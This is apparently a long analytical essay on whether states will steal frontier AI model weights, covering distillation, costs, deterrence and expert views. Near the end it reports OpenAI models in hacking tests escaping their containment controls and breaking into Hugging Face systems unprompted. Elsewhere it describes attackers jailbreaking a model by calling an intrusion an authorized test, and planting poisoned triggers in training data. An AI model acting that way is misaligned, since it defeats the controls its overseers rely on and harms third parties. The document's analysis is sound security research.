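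Distillation does not produce a full copy of a model. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo that foreign companies can't replicate the full capabilities of American models this way. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the leading American ones. Researchers don't know how much further behind the Chinese models would be without distillation. CNAS explains that they would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data to find out. They have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

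### Ideas and the people who have them

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. In RAND's report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal these ideas. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer can't lock them all in one place. Some of the most valuable are very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said an overheard phone call could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experts rated spying through people, and other risks that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, so a state may not need a top-priority operation to get a valuable idea.

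A stolen idea can be worth more than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to train models could do little with such an idea except sell it. Some ideas also give an advantage for only weeks before others find them.

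In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection before weights did. He wrote that developers should already have been protecting those secrets, while weights would matter most as companies approached artificial general intelligence. But he added that developers also had to start work on securing weights right away, because it would take years.

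Hiring people is often legal, and it brings skills that aren't recorded in any file. Lohn says the Chinese government has used both rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, and coercion to bring AI researchers to China, and that American policies helped by driving foreign researchers away. Some of those skills may become easier to steal, because companies are writing down more of what their engineers know for AI agents to use. Lohn warns that an intruder can copy those records.

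### Chips

A state with good ideas but too few chips can't train a frontier model. According to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also buys large volumes of advanced chips legally and gets around export controls by renting computing power through the cloud. Yet Lohn reports that by late April 2026 China had bought none of the chips Washington had newly allowed it to buy. He thinks Beijing accepts shortages to build up its own chip industry.

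In ChinaTalk's *Jordan Talks AI with Sebastian Mallaby*, the China analyst Jordan Schneider argues that computing power will be a more lasting advantage than model quality. If so, a state with a billion dollars might do better to spend it on chips, which can train and run any model for years, than on stealing weights. But chips also make theft more attractive, because a thief with more of them can run more copies of a stolen model.

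The table compares the six routes. Only the costs of distillation and weight theft come from published estimates, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Route | Cost | Delay | What the state gets | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to tens of millions of dollars per campaign | Weeks or months after release | A weaker model of its own | High, since the developer sees the requests |
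| Stealing ideas | Very little for a conversation, much more for a spy | Months or years, since it still has to train a model | Better models over several generations | Low for talk, higher for copied files |
| Hiring staff | High salaries | Months or years | Skills that files don't contain | Low, and often legal |
| Open-weight models | Free to download | A few months behind the frontier | A complete model to run privately | None |
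| Buying or smuggling chips | Billions of dollars | Years | The means to train and run any model | High for large-scale smuggling |
| Stealing weights | Up to $10 million for an ordinary operation, $1 billion for a top-priority one | Up to years to prepare, then very little | A complete frontier model, possibly an unreleased one | Low if it runs the model in secret, high if it sells or publishes it |

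### What only the weights provide

An open-weight model offers much of what makes stolen weights attractive. A state can run it privately, remove its safeguards and train it further, and nobody can switch it off. Stealing the best model would add the difference in ability between the two. That difference is a few months of progress for a model already in public use, but it can be much larger for one the developer hasn't released.

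Anthropic's account of its own users shows why private use is valuable. The company watched a group use Claude to plan and carry out operations against more than 20 organizations, then shared what it had learned with the authorities. The group's activity matched Russian state espionage. Two Chinese services, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also exposed users to Anthropic by secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. Other requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Any of these users could have avoided the exposure by running a free model on their own machines, but it would have been less capable.

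A thief would also have better material for training other models. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning rather than the full reasoning, which makes the output less useful for distillation. Someone with the weights could read the full reasoning and generate as much of it as their chips allowed. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column, argues that Chinese developers could get around the limits on chips by using a stolen model to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run. But the thief would have to produce the training data on its own chips, whereas ordinary distillation uses the American company's.

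Unreleased models are the clearest reason to steal weights, because a company can't distill a model it can't query. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Lohn says China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing because the best models now give their users an advantage in hacking. He told the commission that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal it. That slightly overstates the case, because the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview that same month could use it without its weights until Anthropic cut them off.

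### Why a state might not trust or need a stolen model

A stolen model may contain hidden behavior. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger, a phrase that makes a model act differently. He thinks the Chinese government is well aware that a foreign model could carry its designer's worldview or respond to its developer's triggers. Banerjee suggests that a developer could plant a trigger to recognize its model if a thief offered it to the public. Distrust would limit some uses more than others. A state could still have the model write attack programs, since an operator can test whether they work, but an army can't easily test whether a model that helps run its weapons will behave differently in a war.

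China may also be less interested in frontier AI than American companies are. In Lohn's view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants its models to reach as many users as possible and offers free ones that are good enough for many jobs. Distillation suits that strategy better than theft, because companies can publish distilled models as their own work, while the state would have to keep a stolen model hidden. Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the frontier. But Chinese companies have put great effort into copying the best American models, so they evidently value some frontier capabilities.

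### Comparing the cost of theft with the cost of training

The usual reply is that theft saves an enormous amount of money. In the 2024 interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that a thief with the weights bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure. Training has since become more expensive. CNAS cites a projection by Epoch AI that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Aschenbrenner goes further and says that an adversary need only steal one file to match trillions of dollars of spending.

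Whether the saving justifies an operation depends on the chance of success. If a theft would save S dollars and an attempt costs C, the attempt pays on average when the chance of success is above C ÷ S. Suppose the state would otherwise spend $500 million on a training run. For an ordinary operation, at RAND's upper limit of $10 million, the break-even chance is

$10 million ÷ $500 million = 2 percent.

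A top-priority operation to steal weights that costs $1 billion would not pay for itself by saving the state a $500 million training run, even if it were certain to succeed. With a 50 percent chance of success, it would have to save $2 billion to break even. The saving could be that large if it includes years of research and failed experiments. The state may also already own many of the tools it needs. If the operation required only $200 million in new money, a 40 percent chance of success would be enough to justify it against the $500 million run.

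The savings from theft often depend on what the state would otherwise have done, rather than on the cost of training from scratch. A state that could distill a slightly weaker model for $30 million saves at most $30 million by stealing the better one, and any further benefit has to come from the difference in quality. A state that would never have trained a frontier model saves nothing on training, but it gains an ability it didn't have. Savings matter least to a state that can't get enough chips to train such a model at any price, since theft may be its only way to have one.

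Aschenbrenner's version also leaves out that the spending he describes pays for data centers, power and staff as well as one model, and a state that steals the weights gets only the model. A state with 500 of the GPT-4-era chips described earlier could run about 20 copies of a 2-terabyte model. That could be plenty for a hacking unit, since one copy can handle many requests at once, but it would be far too little for a national research program.

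### How quickly the advantage fades

A stolen model starts losing value as soon as others can match it. If the computing power needed to match a model keeps halving every eight months, one that cost $500 million to train would cost about $177 million to match after a year, assuming chip prices stay the same and the state learns of the improved methods.

The frontier also moves on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods triple the effect of a given amount of computing power each year, while developers use about five times as much of it. Together these give

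3 × 5 = 15

times as much effective computing power for each year's best models as for the previous year's. A thief with a year-old model therefore has one that the newest models have left well behind, even though the file itself works as well as it ever did.

A state's head start from a theft is roughly the number of months the developer keeps the model in-house, plus the number that others need to match it after release, minus the number the thief needs to get it running. If free models catch up three months after release and the thief is ready two months after release, the theft buys

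0 + 3 − 2 = 1 month.

If the thief instead takes two months to steal a newly finished model that the developer keeps in-house for six, the theft buys

6 + 3 − 2 = 7 months.

If a limit on outgoing data meant that a stolen model took 200 days to send out, the thief would gain no head start, because a free equivalent would be publicly available sooner. Such a limit can therefore remove the motive for some thefts even when it doesn't prevent them. The motive is stronger for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, because the thief can use even a short head start to build a better model before the stolen one becomes outdated.

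### What happens when other routes close

The agencies advise companies to detect distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them. If Anthropic is right that closing other routes makes weight theft more attractive, following this advice would add to that incentive.

So far, blocked distillers have mostly found other ways to distill. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. As long as one leading developer is easy to distill, the other developers' defenses against distillation can't make theft much more appealing.

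Companies run the distillation campaigns, and a company that can spend $30 million on fraudulent accounts may not be able to recruit spies or break into a data center. For distillation controls to cause more top-priority thefts, an intelligence service would have to steal the weights, and the government would have to trust a company with them. That is possible in China, but the agencies claim only that the government probably knew about the distillation, not that it directed it.

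When developers keep a model to themselves, rivals cannot distill it because they have no access to its outputs. Theft is then the main way for rivals to get the model's abilities before they build something as good.

### Which states would steal which models

For most models on public sale, making it a top priority to steal the weights would be a poor choice for any state. Chinese developers can distill such a model while they improve their own, and a state without frontier developers can download a nearly equal model a few months later. The exceptions are models with an unusually long lead or a valuable skill that safeguards keep distillers from copying, as Fable's safeguards did.

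China would gain most from stealing an in-house model that speeds up AI research. It has the engineers to use one and the developers to build on the results, though a shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run. Russia also has capable spies but far fewer chips, so it would gain more from a model that excels at hacking, which a small unit could use on a modest number of machines. A state that can neither steal a model nor run it well would do better with free models.

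The motive premise is therefore convincing for a few unreleased models and much weaker for the rest. The strong claim depends on those few, because only such a model would make a state spend years attacking the best possible defense. The default claim can hold with a weaker motive. If leading developers are at about SL3, as the reported ratings suggest, an ordinary operation may be enough, and at a cost of $10 million a state could reasonably try one against almost any frontier model.

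## Whether political costs could hold a state back

A state that could steal a model's weights might still choose not to if getting caught would do it more harm than the model is worth. The argument for inevitable theft assumes, in its persistence premise, that political and other costs will not stop a top-tier state that has made the weights a top priority.

### What it would take to deter a theft

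Someone has to notice the theft, trace it to a state with enough confidence to act, and respond in a way that hurts more than the weights help. A state that weighs these things coldly will hold back only if

P(detected) × P(attributed) × cost of the response > value of the weights.

P(attributed) is the chance that investigators can trace a theft once they have noticed it. The cost of the response is the harm the thief expects from it, allowing for the chance that the victim's government does nothing. This excludes sanctions the country would face even if it didn't steal the weights.

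Suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to a state, which expects a 40 percent chance that the developer notices the theft and a 50 percent chance that investigators then trace it. The response has to cost the state more than

$2 billion ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = $10 billion.

If the state thinks the victim will carry out its threat only half the time, the threatened penalty has to be $20 billion. The table shows how the required penalty changes with other invented numbers.

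| Value of the weights | Chance of detection | Chance of attribution | Response must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 40% | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| $2 billion | 40% | 50% | $10 billion |
| $2 billion | 80% | 75% | $3.3 billion |
| $2 billion | 40% | 20% | $25 billion |
| $100 billion | 80% | 75% | $167 billion |

The condition assumes that the theft is certain to succeed. If an attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, and a failed attempt is as likely to bring punishment as a successful one, the $2 billion prize is worth $500 million on average and a $2.5 billion penalty is enough to deter the attempt. Better security therefore reduces the penalty needed for deterrence.

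Repeated attempts also make the state more likely to be identified. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being traced to the state, the chance that at least one of ten is traced is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. This risk matters most for the strong claim, because under the default claim a state may have the weights after one or two attempts, before anyone has responded.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

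The best evidence that political pressure can reduce hacking is an agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. In 2015 the United States threatened sanctions over Chinese theft of trade secrets, and in September the two presidents announced that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* says the threat seemed to have worked, but raises the possibility that China was only maneuvering to avoid sanctions and save the presidents' summit.

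Chinese hacking of American companies did fall. The security company FireEye examined 182 compromises of US targets by 72 Chinese groups. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, FireEye counted more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, and only a handful after the agreement. A FireEye author wrote on the national security law website Lawfare that the company also saw a dramatic drop in attacks on firms doing genetic research, a field that China considered a priority.

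But most of the decline came before the agreement. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, which counts the attacks differently, reports that they fell from a peak of just over 70 a month in September 2013 to 10 a month by the start of September 2015, before the presidents met. FireEye's chief intelligence strategist thought China could accept the deal because it had already changed direction.

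FireEye mainly credited Xi's own reforms. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, summarizing FireEye's report in Lawfare in 2016, wrote that Xi was centralizing control of military and government hackers, and that an anti-corruption campaign was stopping officials from using state resources for private ends. FireEye gave a secondary role to American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014. So the pressure may have helped, but it was pushing Xi toward changes he already wanted.

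Some of the hacking may also have become harder to detect or moved to other countries. CFR's *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* notes that attackers may have become stealthier, and that the security company Kaspersky saw Chinese hacking of Russian defense, nuclear and aviation firms nearly triple in early 2016.

The lull did not last. Asia Times quotes a 2018 finding by the US Trade Representative that China was still breaking into American firms for commercial information, in breach of the agreement. A later update reached the same conclusion, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The Trade Representative was building a case against Chinese trade practices and had a reason to stress violations, but private investigators also reported renewed activity.

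The reasons hacking recovered are less clear. The legal article *Attribution by Indictment* cites a November 2015 news report that China had shifted commercial hacking from its army to a civilian agency after the indictments. If so, hacking had declined partly because the civilian hackers needed time to take over. Relations also worsened in 2018, when China and the United States imposed tariffs on each other, leaving China with less goodwill to protect. Both explanations suggest that a state holds back only as long as it has reasons to, and a developer has to protect a valuable model through changes in both governments.

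The agreement also did not cover much of what a state might want from frontier weights. It banned theft for commercial advantage, but spying on government and military targets remained "fair game" (Carrier Management, 2016). A state that stole a model would have broken the agreement by giving it to its AI companies, but could have argued that giving it to its military hackers was allowed.

### Indictments and sanctions

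American prosecutors have charged many foreign hackers, but few reach a courtroom. Maurer and Hinck (2019) described a four-year trend of publicly charging hackers backed by foreign states. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* points out that hackers who stay in China will almost certainly never stand trial. Xu Yanjun, the officer who tried to get jet-engine secrets, went to prison because he traveled to Belgium.

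Nobody has measured how much hacking the charges prevented, since that would require knowing how much there would have been without them. But the security company CrowdStrike found in 2019 that the activities of indicted state groups "show no signs of diminishing", according to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019). Goldsmith judged in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) that the strategy had failed, two years after relaying FireEye's view that it had helped. Maurer and Hinck reply that charges have purposes besides deterrence, such as putting evidence on record and supporting sanctions and other measures.

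Indictments are also slow. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* warns that if charges take a year or more, states may have an incentive to run longer and more aggressive operations, because their officers can expect to gain more before anyone names them. A model that stays worth stealing for 18 months could be nearly obsolete by the time prosecutors act.

Sanctions have a similar record. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* cites experts who say that asset freezes and travel bans largely fail to deter intelligence officers, although they make operations harder for the people and firms around them. These sanctions take nothing from an officer who never planned to visit New York or open a bank account there.

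These penalties fall on individuals, but a government decides whether to carry out a top-priority theft. To change that decision, a penalty would have to hurt the whole country, and that would be expensive for the country imposing it too. Punishing the thief also doesn't bring the weights back, so a government that has lost them may decide that a trade war would only add to its losses. A state that expects this will take the threat of such penalties less seriously.

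### Naming six Chinese companies

In September 2026, US agencies responded to one way of copying American AI by issuing an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The advisory followed months of lesser steps. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reports that in April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a separate protest to Beijing. According to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, and the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Senior US officials then threatened investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions.

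Beijing answered each public accusation with one of its own. In July its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also called distillation a normal practice, said American firms had distilled Chinese models, and offered talks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

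The United States mostly did not impose the threatened penalties. By June, an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). By mid-October, it had still not listed any company over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

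Relations between the two leaders even warmed. Weeks after the advisory, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they held hands and hugged briefly, though disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Washington had announced tighter limits on chip sales three days earlier. But it had been restricting those sales since 2022 for broader military reasons, so the new limits are hard to count as a penalty for distillation.

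Detection and attribution were close to certain in this case, yet the response did China little harm. This weakens the case for deterrence, because most thefts of weights would be harder to notice and trace. But Washington might punish a theft of weights more severely than distillation. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American companies use it too, so Beijing could openly defend it as a normal way to train a model. It would struggle to defend breaking into a developer's servers that way, and would probably deny the theft instead, as it routinely does when Western researchers accuse it of hacking.

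### Whether AI makes a theft harder to trace

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in the opinion article *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to trace and punish. American AI companies can report hackers who use their models, but the companies behind Chinese models do not report such incidents. When hackers run an open-weight model themselves, no company sees their requests.

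Lee's main example is an attack on Taiwan in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the work as an authorized security test. Dream, the Israeli firm that analyzed the attack, could not determine which model the attackers used. In another case, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 saw hackers linked to the Chinese state more than double their attacks after giving part of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

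Investigations are harder when the model company can't provide evidence, but investigators can still trace an attack through the servers, the stolen data, the choice of victims and the attackers' mistakes, without knowing which model carried it out. TeamT5 connected the attackers it investigated to the Chinese state even though they used open models. The larger danger may be the number of attacks, since investigators would have less time for each if attacks doubled. Lee's examples don't show whether the share of attacks that investigators can trace has fallen.

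Hackers also hide behind botnets, large networks of hijacked household devices that other parties sometimes manage. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners described a "major shift" by Chinese hackers toward using them. According to a Lawfare column, this shift makes a defender's job harder but gives governments something to disrupt.

Governments can still trace large operations, given enough time. In August 2026, the advisory *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026) named a group of Chinese contractors, and the Justice Department seized the internet domains they used. Lee writes that the contractors' employer worked for China's Ministry of State Security and its army, and that the group had operated since May 2018. The attribution was detailed, but it came eight years after the group began operating,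 and the announced response took away the group's equipment.

### Ordinary spying and a weapon-like prize

States have always spied on one another and mostly tolerate it, partly because they want to keep doing it themselves. The United States announced no sanctions on China for taking the background files of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. An intelligence service that steals AI weights could reasonably expect the same treatment: angry statements, a few expelled diplomats and charges against officers who will never appear in court.

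Frontier weights, however, may be closer to a weapon than to a personnel file. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, seems to regard them that way. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. A government that lost such a model might respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary spying. But whatever makes the model dangerous also makes it more valuable to the thief, so the punishment and the reward for theft would both grow, and deterrence would not necessarily get stronger.

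The theft of the atomic bomb design gives little reason to expect a harsh response to a state that steals AI weights. Klaus Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested its copy of the bomb. Britain imprisoned him, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, two other members of the spy network. Neither government imposed a specific penalty on the Soviet Union. A state that gains enough power from a theft may be too dangerous to punish.

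A state may also hold back for a reason that doesn't depend on the victim's government. An agent inside a developer can pass on research ideas for years, and a hidden foothold in its network can keep producing documents. Copying the weights puts both at risk, because it involves moving an enormous file past the controls that the developer watches most closely. Suppose such a source is worth $300 million a year and would otherwise last five more years. If stealing the weights has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, the theft carries an expected cost of

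0.5 × 5 × $300 million = $750 million,

whether or not anyone traces it to a state. FireEye saw behavior in 2016 that would fit such patience. Chinese hackers had put back doors in at least two American companies, but the firm found no evidence that they had taken data. They may also have been using those companies as a way into the government, since both had government contracts.

Reluctance to expose intelligence sources protects ordinary models best. An intelligence service would be foolish to expose a good source to steal a model that will have a free equivalent in three months. It might keep the source for years to use when a developer finishes a model that automates AI research. That theft would matter most, and the premise that states have a motive to steal weights is also strongest for such a model.

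### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to deter states from seeking dominance through AI, not from stealing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which sets out the proposal, argues that no great power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it, or let a rival risk losing control of such a system. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project. Each state, expecting this, would hold back from a bid for dominance, much as the fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers.

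"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks possible attacks from least to most severe: spying on a developer's staff and messages, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, physical attacks, and wider hostilities. It classes stealing model weights as covert sabotage, alongside secretly spoiling a training run. Theft doesn't damage the developer's project, but it ends the developer's sole possession of the model, which is what a rival fears.

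In this scheme, theft helps enforce deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to make themselves immune to it. They call security against a superpower implausible, and think that pursuing it could take years, drive away foreign researchers and still fail. They argue that such security would also raise the risk of escalation, because a rival that can't see into a project or copy its results has fewer mild ways to respond. They would rather protect weights from terrorists and from employees who want to publish them. They consider the public release of a model that can help build weapons a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival state.

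If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a developer that reached SL5 might reduce its risk of theft but increase its risk of sabotage. But a state that has stolen the weights could still have reason to sabotage the leader, because it may remain far behind if it lacks the chips to run many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue from states' incentives and nuclear history. They don't show that any government has adopted a policy of threatening sabotage, and a threat can deter only a state that knows about it and believes it.

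The victim of a theft could make the same threat against the thief. Stealing weights in return would do little harm to China, whose developers already publish many of theirs, but spoiling its training runs or disabling its data centers would be expensive for it. Such a threat could be large enough to meet the condition even for a very valuable model. It would work better against a research program than against a hacking unit. A program running thousands of copies of a stolen model needs large data centers, which satellites can find and saboteurs can attack, while a hacking unit needs only a few dozen chips, which could be hidden in a basement.

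## What insiders, officials and security experts say

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend deterrence partly because they think security against a superpower is implausible. Few others say so under their own names. Most of the insiders, former officials and analysts who warn that states will steal frontier weights hold the default claim, and many of them warn because they want someone to build a better defense.

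### The few who hold the strong claim

A search for people who hold the strong claim outright found one pseudonymous commenter and the pessimists among the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report. Nevo relays the pessimists' view in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. RAND didn't name these experts, so outsiders can't tell what they based their view on.

One user of a forum for AI researchers wanted security good enough that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal model weights would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. A former security professional replied that nobody could protect a file in constant use for that long. The commenter added that RAND's SL5 measures wouldn't be enough and that they ignored many standard spying techniques.

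But the commenter then shifted toward the cost claim, arguing that no company would accept SL5's isolation or its controls on suppliers, and that good enough security, if it existed at all, would more or less shut a developer down. The commenter had often told organizations what their stated goals required, then watched them install something weaker and call it equivalent. This is useful evidence about what organizations will adopt, but much weaker evidence about what engineers could build.

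Another writer on the forum thinks attackers have an enormous advantage over any system that needs the internet or gives thousands of people access. Protecting weights from states would be unprecedented, so this writer doesn't expect it to happen. This claim about the default outcome depends on internet access and a large number of people with access, and an SL5 site for in-house models would remove both. The same writer doubts that stopping theft would be desirable, because a state that can't see its rival's best model may assume the worst and race harder.

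Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, debated the question with Brundage on 27 June 2025 in *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, an episode of The AI Policy Podcast. The episode's description lists "AI security doomerism" as a topic but doesn't give either man's view, so it is not evidence that Rohlf holds the strong claim. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, a policy its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had defended. Brundage calls the doomers' view "a reasonable perspective" but rejects it for weights.

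### Company staff and former officials

Anthropic has admitted more plainly than any other company that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated state attacks. The word "yet" limits this admission to the default claim. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly named Chinese industrial espionage as a primary concern for leading developers. This shows that Amodei takes the threat seriously, but not whether he thinks a company could defeat it.

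Amodei favors a federal rule requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold replies that disclosure won't keep spies out, and that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". He thinks a defense with government help is still worth building, and for the most dangerous models he wants the government to audit data centers and vet staff.

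Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, takes a similar view in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He put most developers at SL2 or SL3 in 2024, but thought enough money and a partnership with government could solve the problem. He also warned that government involvement would bring its own risks.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. It also reports that during internal hacking tests, for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, the models got past controls meant to contain them and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. The incident didn't involve a foreign state, but it shows that a leading developer's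 barriers had gaps that a skilled attacker could find.

Two former White House officials spoke to the *Financial Times* for its December 2026 report on security at OpenAI and Anthropic. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to keep out a state like China, as Mehta reports. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". They spoke after US officials revealed that both companies had built software able to break certain encryption standards, which gives foreign intelligence services another reason to want the models.

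Neuberger's view deserves particular weight because she once led intelligence operations at the NSA and so knows how a top-tier state attacks. She wants the law to require stronger defenses, which would be odd if she believed that no defense could work. Her published remarks don't rule out that she thinks better security would stop weaker attackers but only delay the strongest.

### What Nevo and Aschenbrenner actually argue

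Some of the best lines for the inevitability argument come from people who don't believe in it. Nevo asks listeners to imagine a chief executive who is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, or about 36 percent.

That leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one would leak the weights. The result depends heavily on the invented 98 percent figure. If the executive could be 99.8 percent confident in each employee, the chance of a leak would be less than 10 percent.

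Nevo uses the calculation to argue for giving fewer people a readable copy. In 2024, he said, hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the developers that took security most seriously. Researchers who needed to run their own code on the weights could do so under a limit on output, for which his example was 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte file takes

16 trillion bits ÷ 100 bits per second = 160 billion seconds,

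or about 5,000 years. A thousand researchers who pooled their allowances would need five years.

He also directly rejects the strong claim that nothing can stop a top-tier state. He says this view "slightly overstates it", because countries have wanted some information and failed to get it. He gives no examples, and the word "slightly" puts him fairly close to the pessimists. But he is much more dismissive of the experts who thought standard industry practice would be enough, since known attacks have proved them wrong.

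Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, was one of Nevo's co-authors on the 2023 interim version of the RAND report. He probably would not have put his name to a study of how to protect weights if he thought the effort was hopeless.

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American developers were "basically handing" the secrets of advanced AI to China. In Situational Awareness, he cites an unnamed senior security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI system if it made them its top priority, even if companies made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project would reduce the chance of theft to below 10 percent, which would easily meet the four-in-five standard. The expert therefore accepted the default claim and rejected the strong one.

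Aschenbrenner himself says that the size of the task "shouldn't lead to fatalism". He thought China had not yet recognized how important AI would become, so developers only had to stay ahead of the effort it was actually making. He also points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the valuable part in an hour-long conversation. Those firms are a better precedent for protecting research ideas than weights, and he doesn't say whether any state has made stealing from them a top priority.

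He also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. That would be an extreme form of the default claim, but Andreessen was describing the developers' security at the time, which he compared to Swiss cheese.

Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Chinese models have stayed about half a year behind. This is consistent with leaks, but also with Chinese companies relying on distillation and their own research. The prediction might have come true without anyone outside the intelligence services being able to tell.

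### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a future theft is the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. In early 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model, Agent-2, with help from informants inside the company. The US government finds out within a month and starts helping OpenBrain defend itself.

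OpenBrain's quickest fix is to close many of the fast internet connections out of its data centers. Its next model, Agent-3, is a file of about 10 terabytes, and another theft like the first would now take more than three months. Inspectors search the data centers, and American intelligence watches for signs that China is preparing a larger operation. China doesn't steal another of OpenBrain's models.

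One author later gave two reasons for including only one theft. A company working with the government could quickly make a second attempt harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China would also gain less from a second theft, because the first had left it only two or three months behind. But the author called the decision a toss-up. A researcher who had commented on a draft came to think that China would probably have stolen the weights again. Developers seemed to be moving toward smaller models with more training, and thieves seemed able to compress files further than expected, so limits on outgoing data would delay a theft less.

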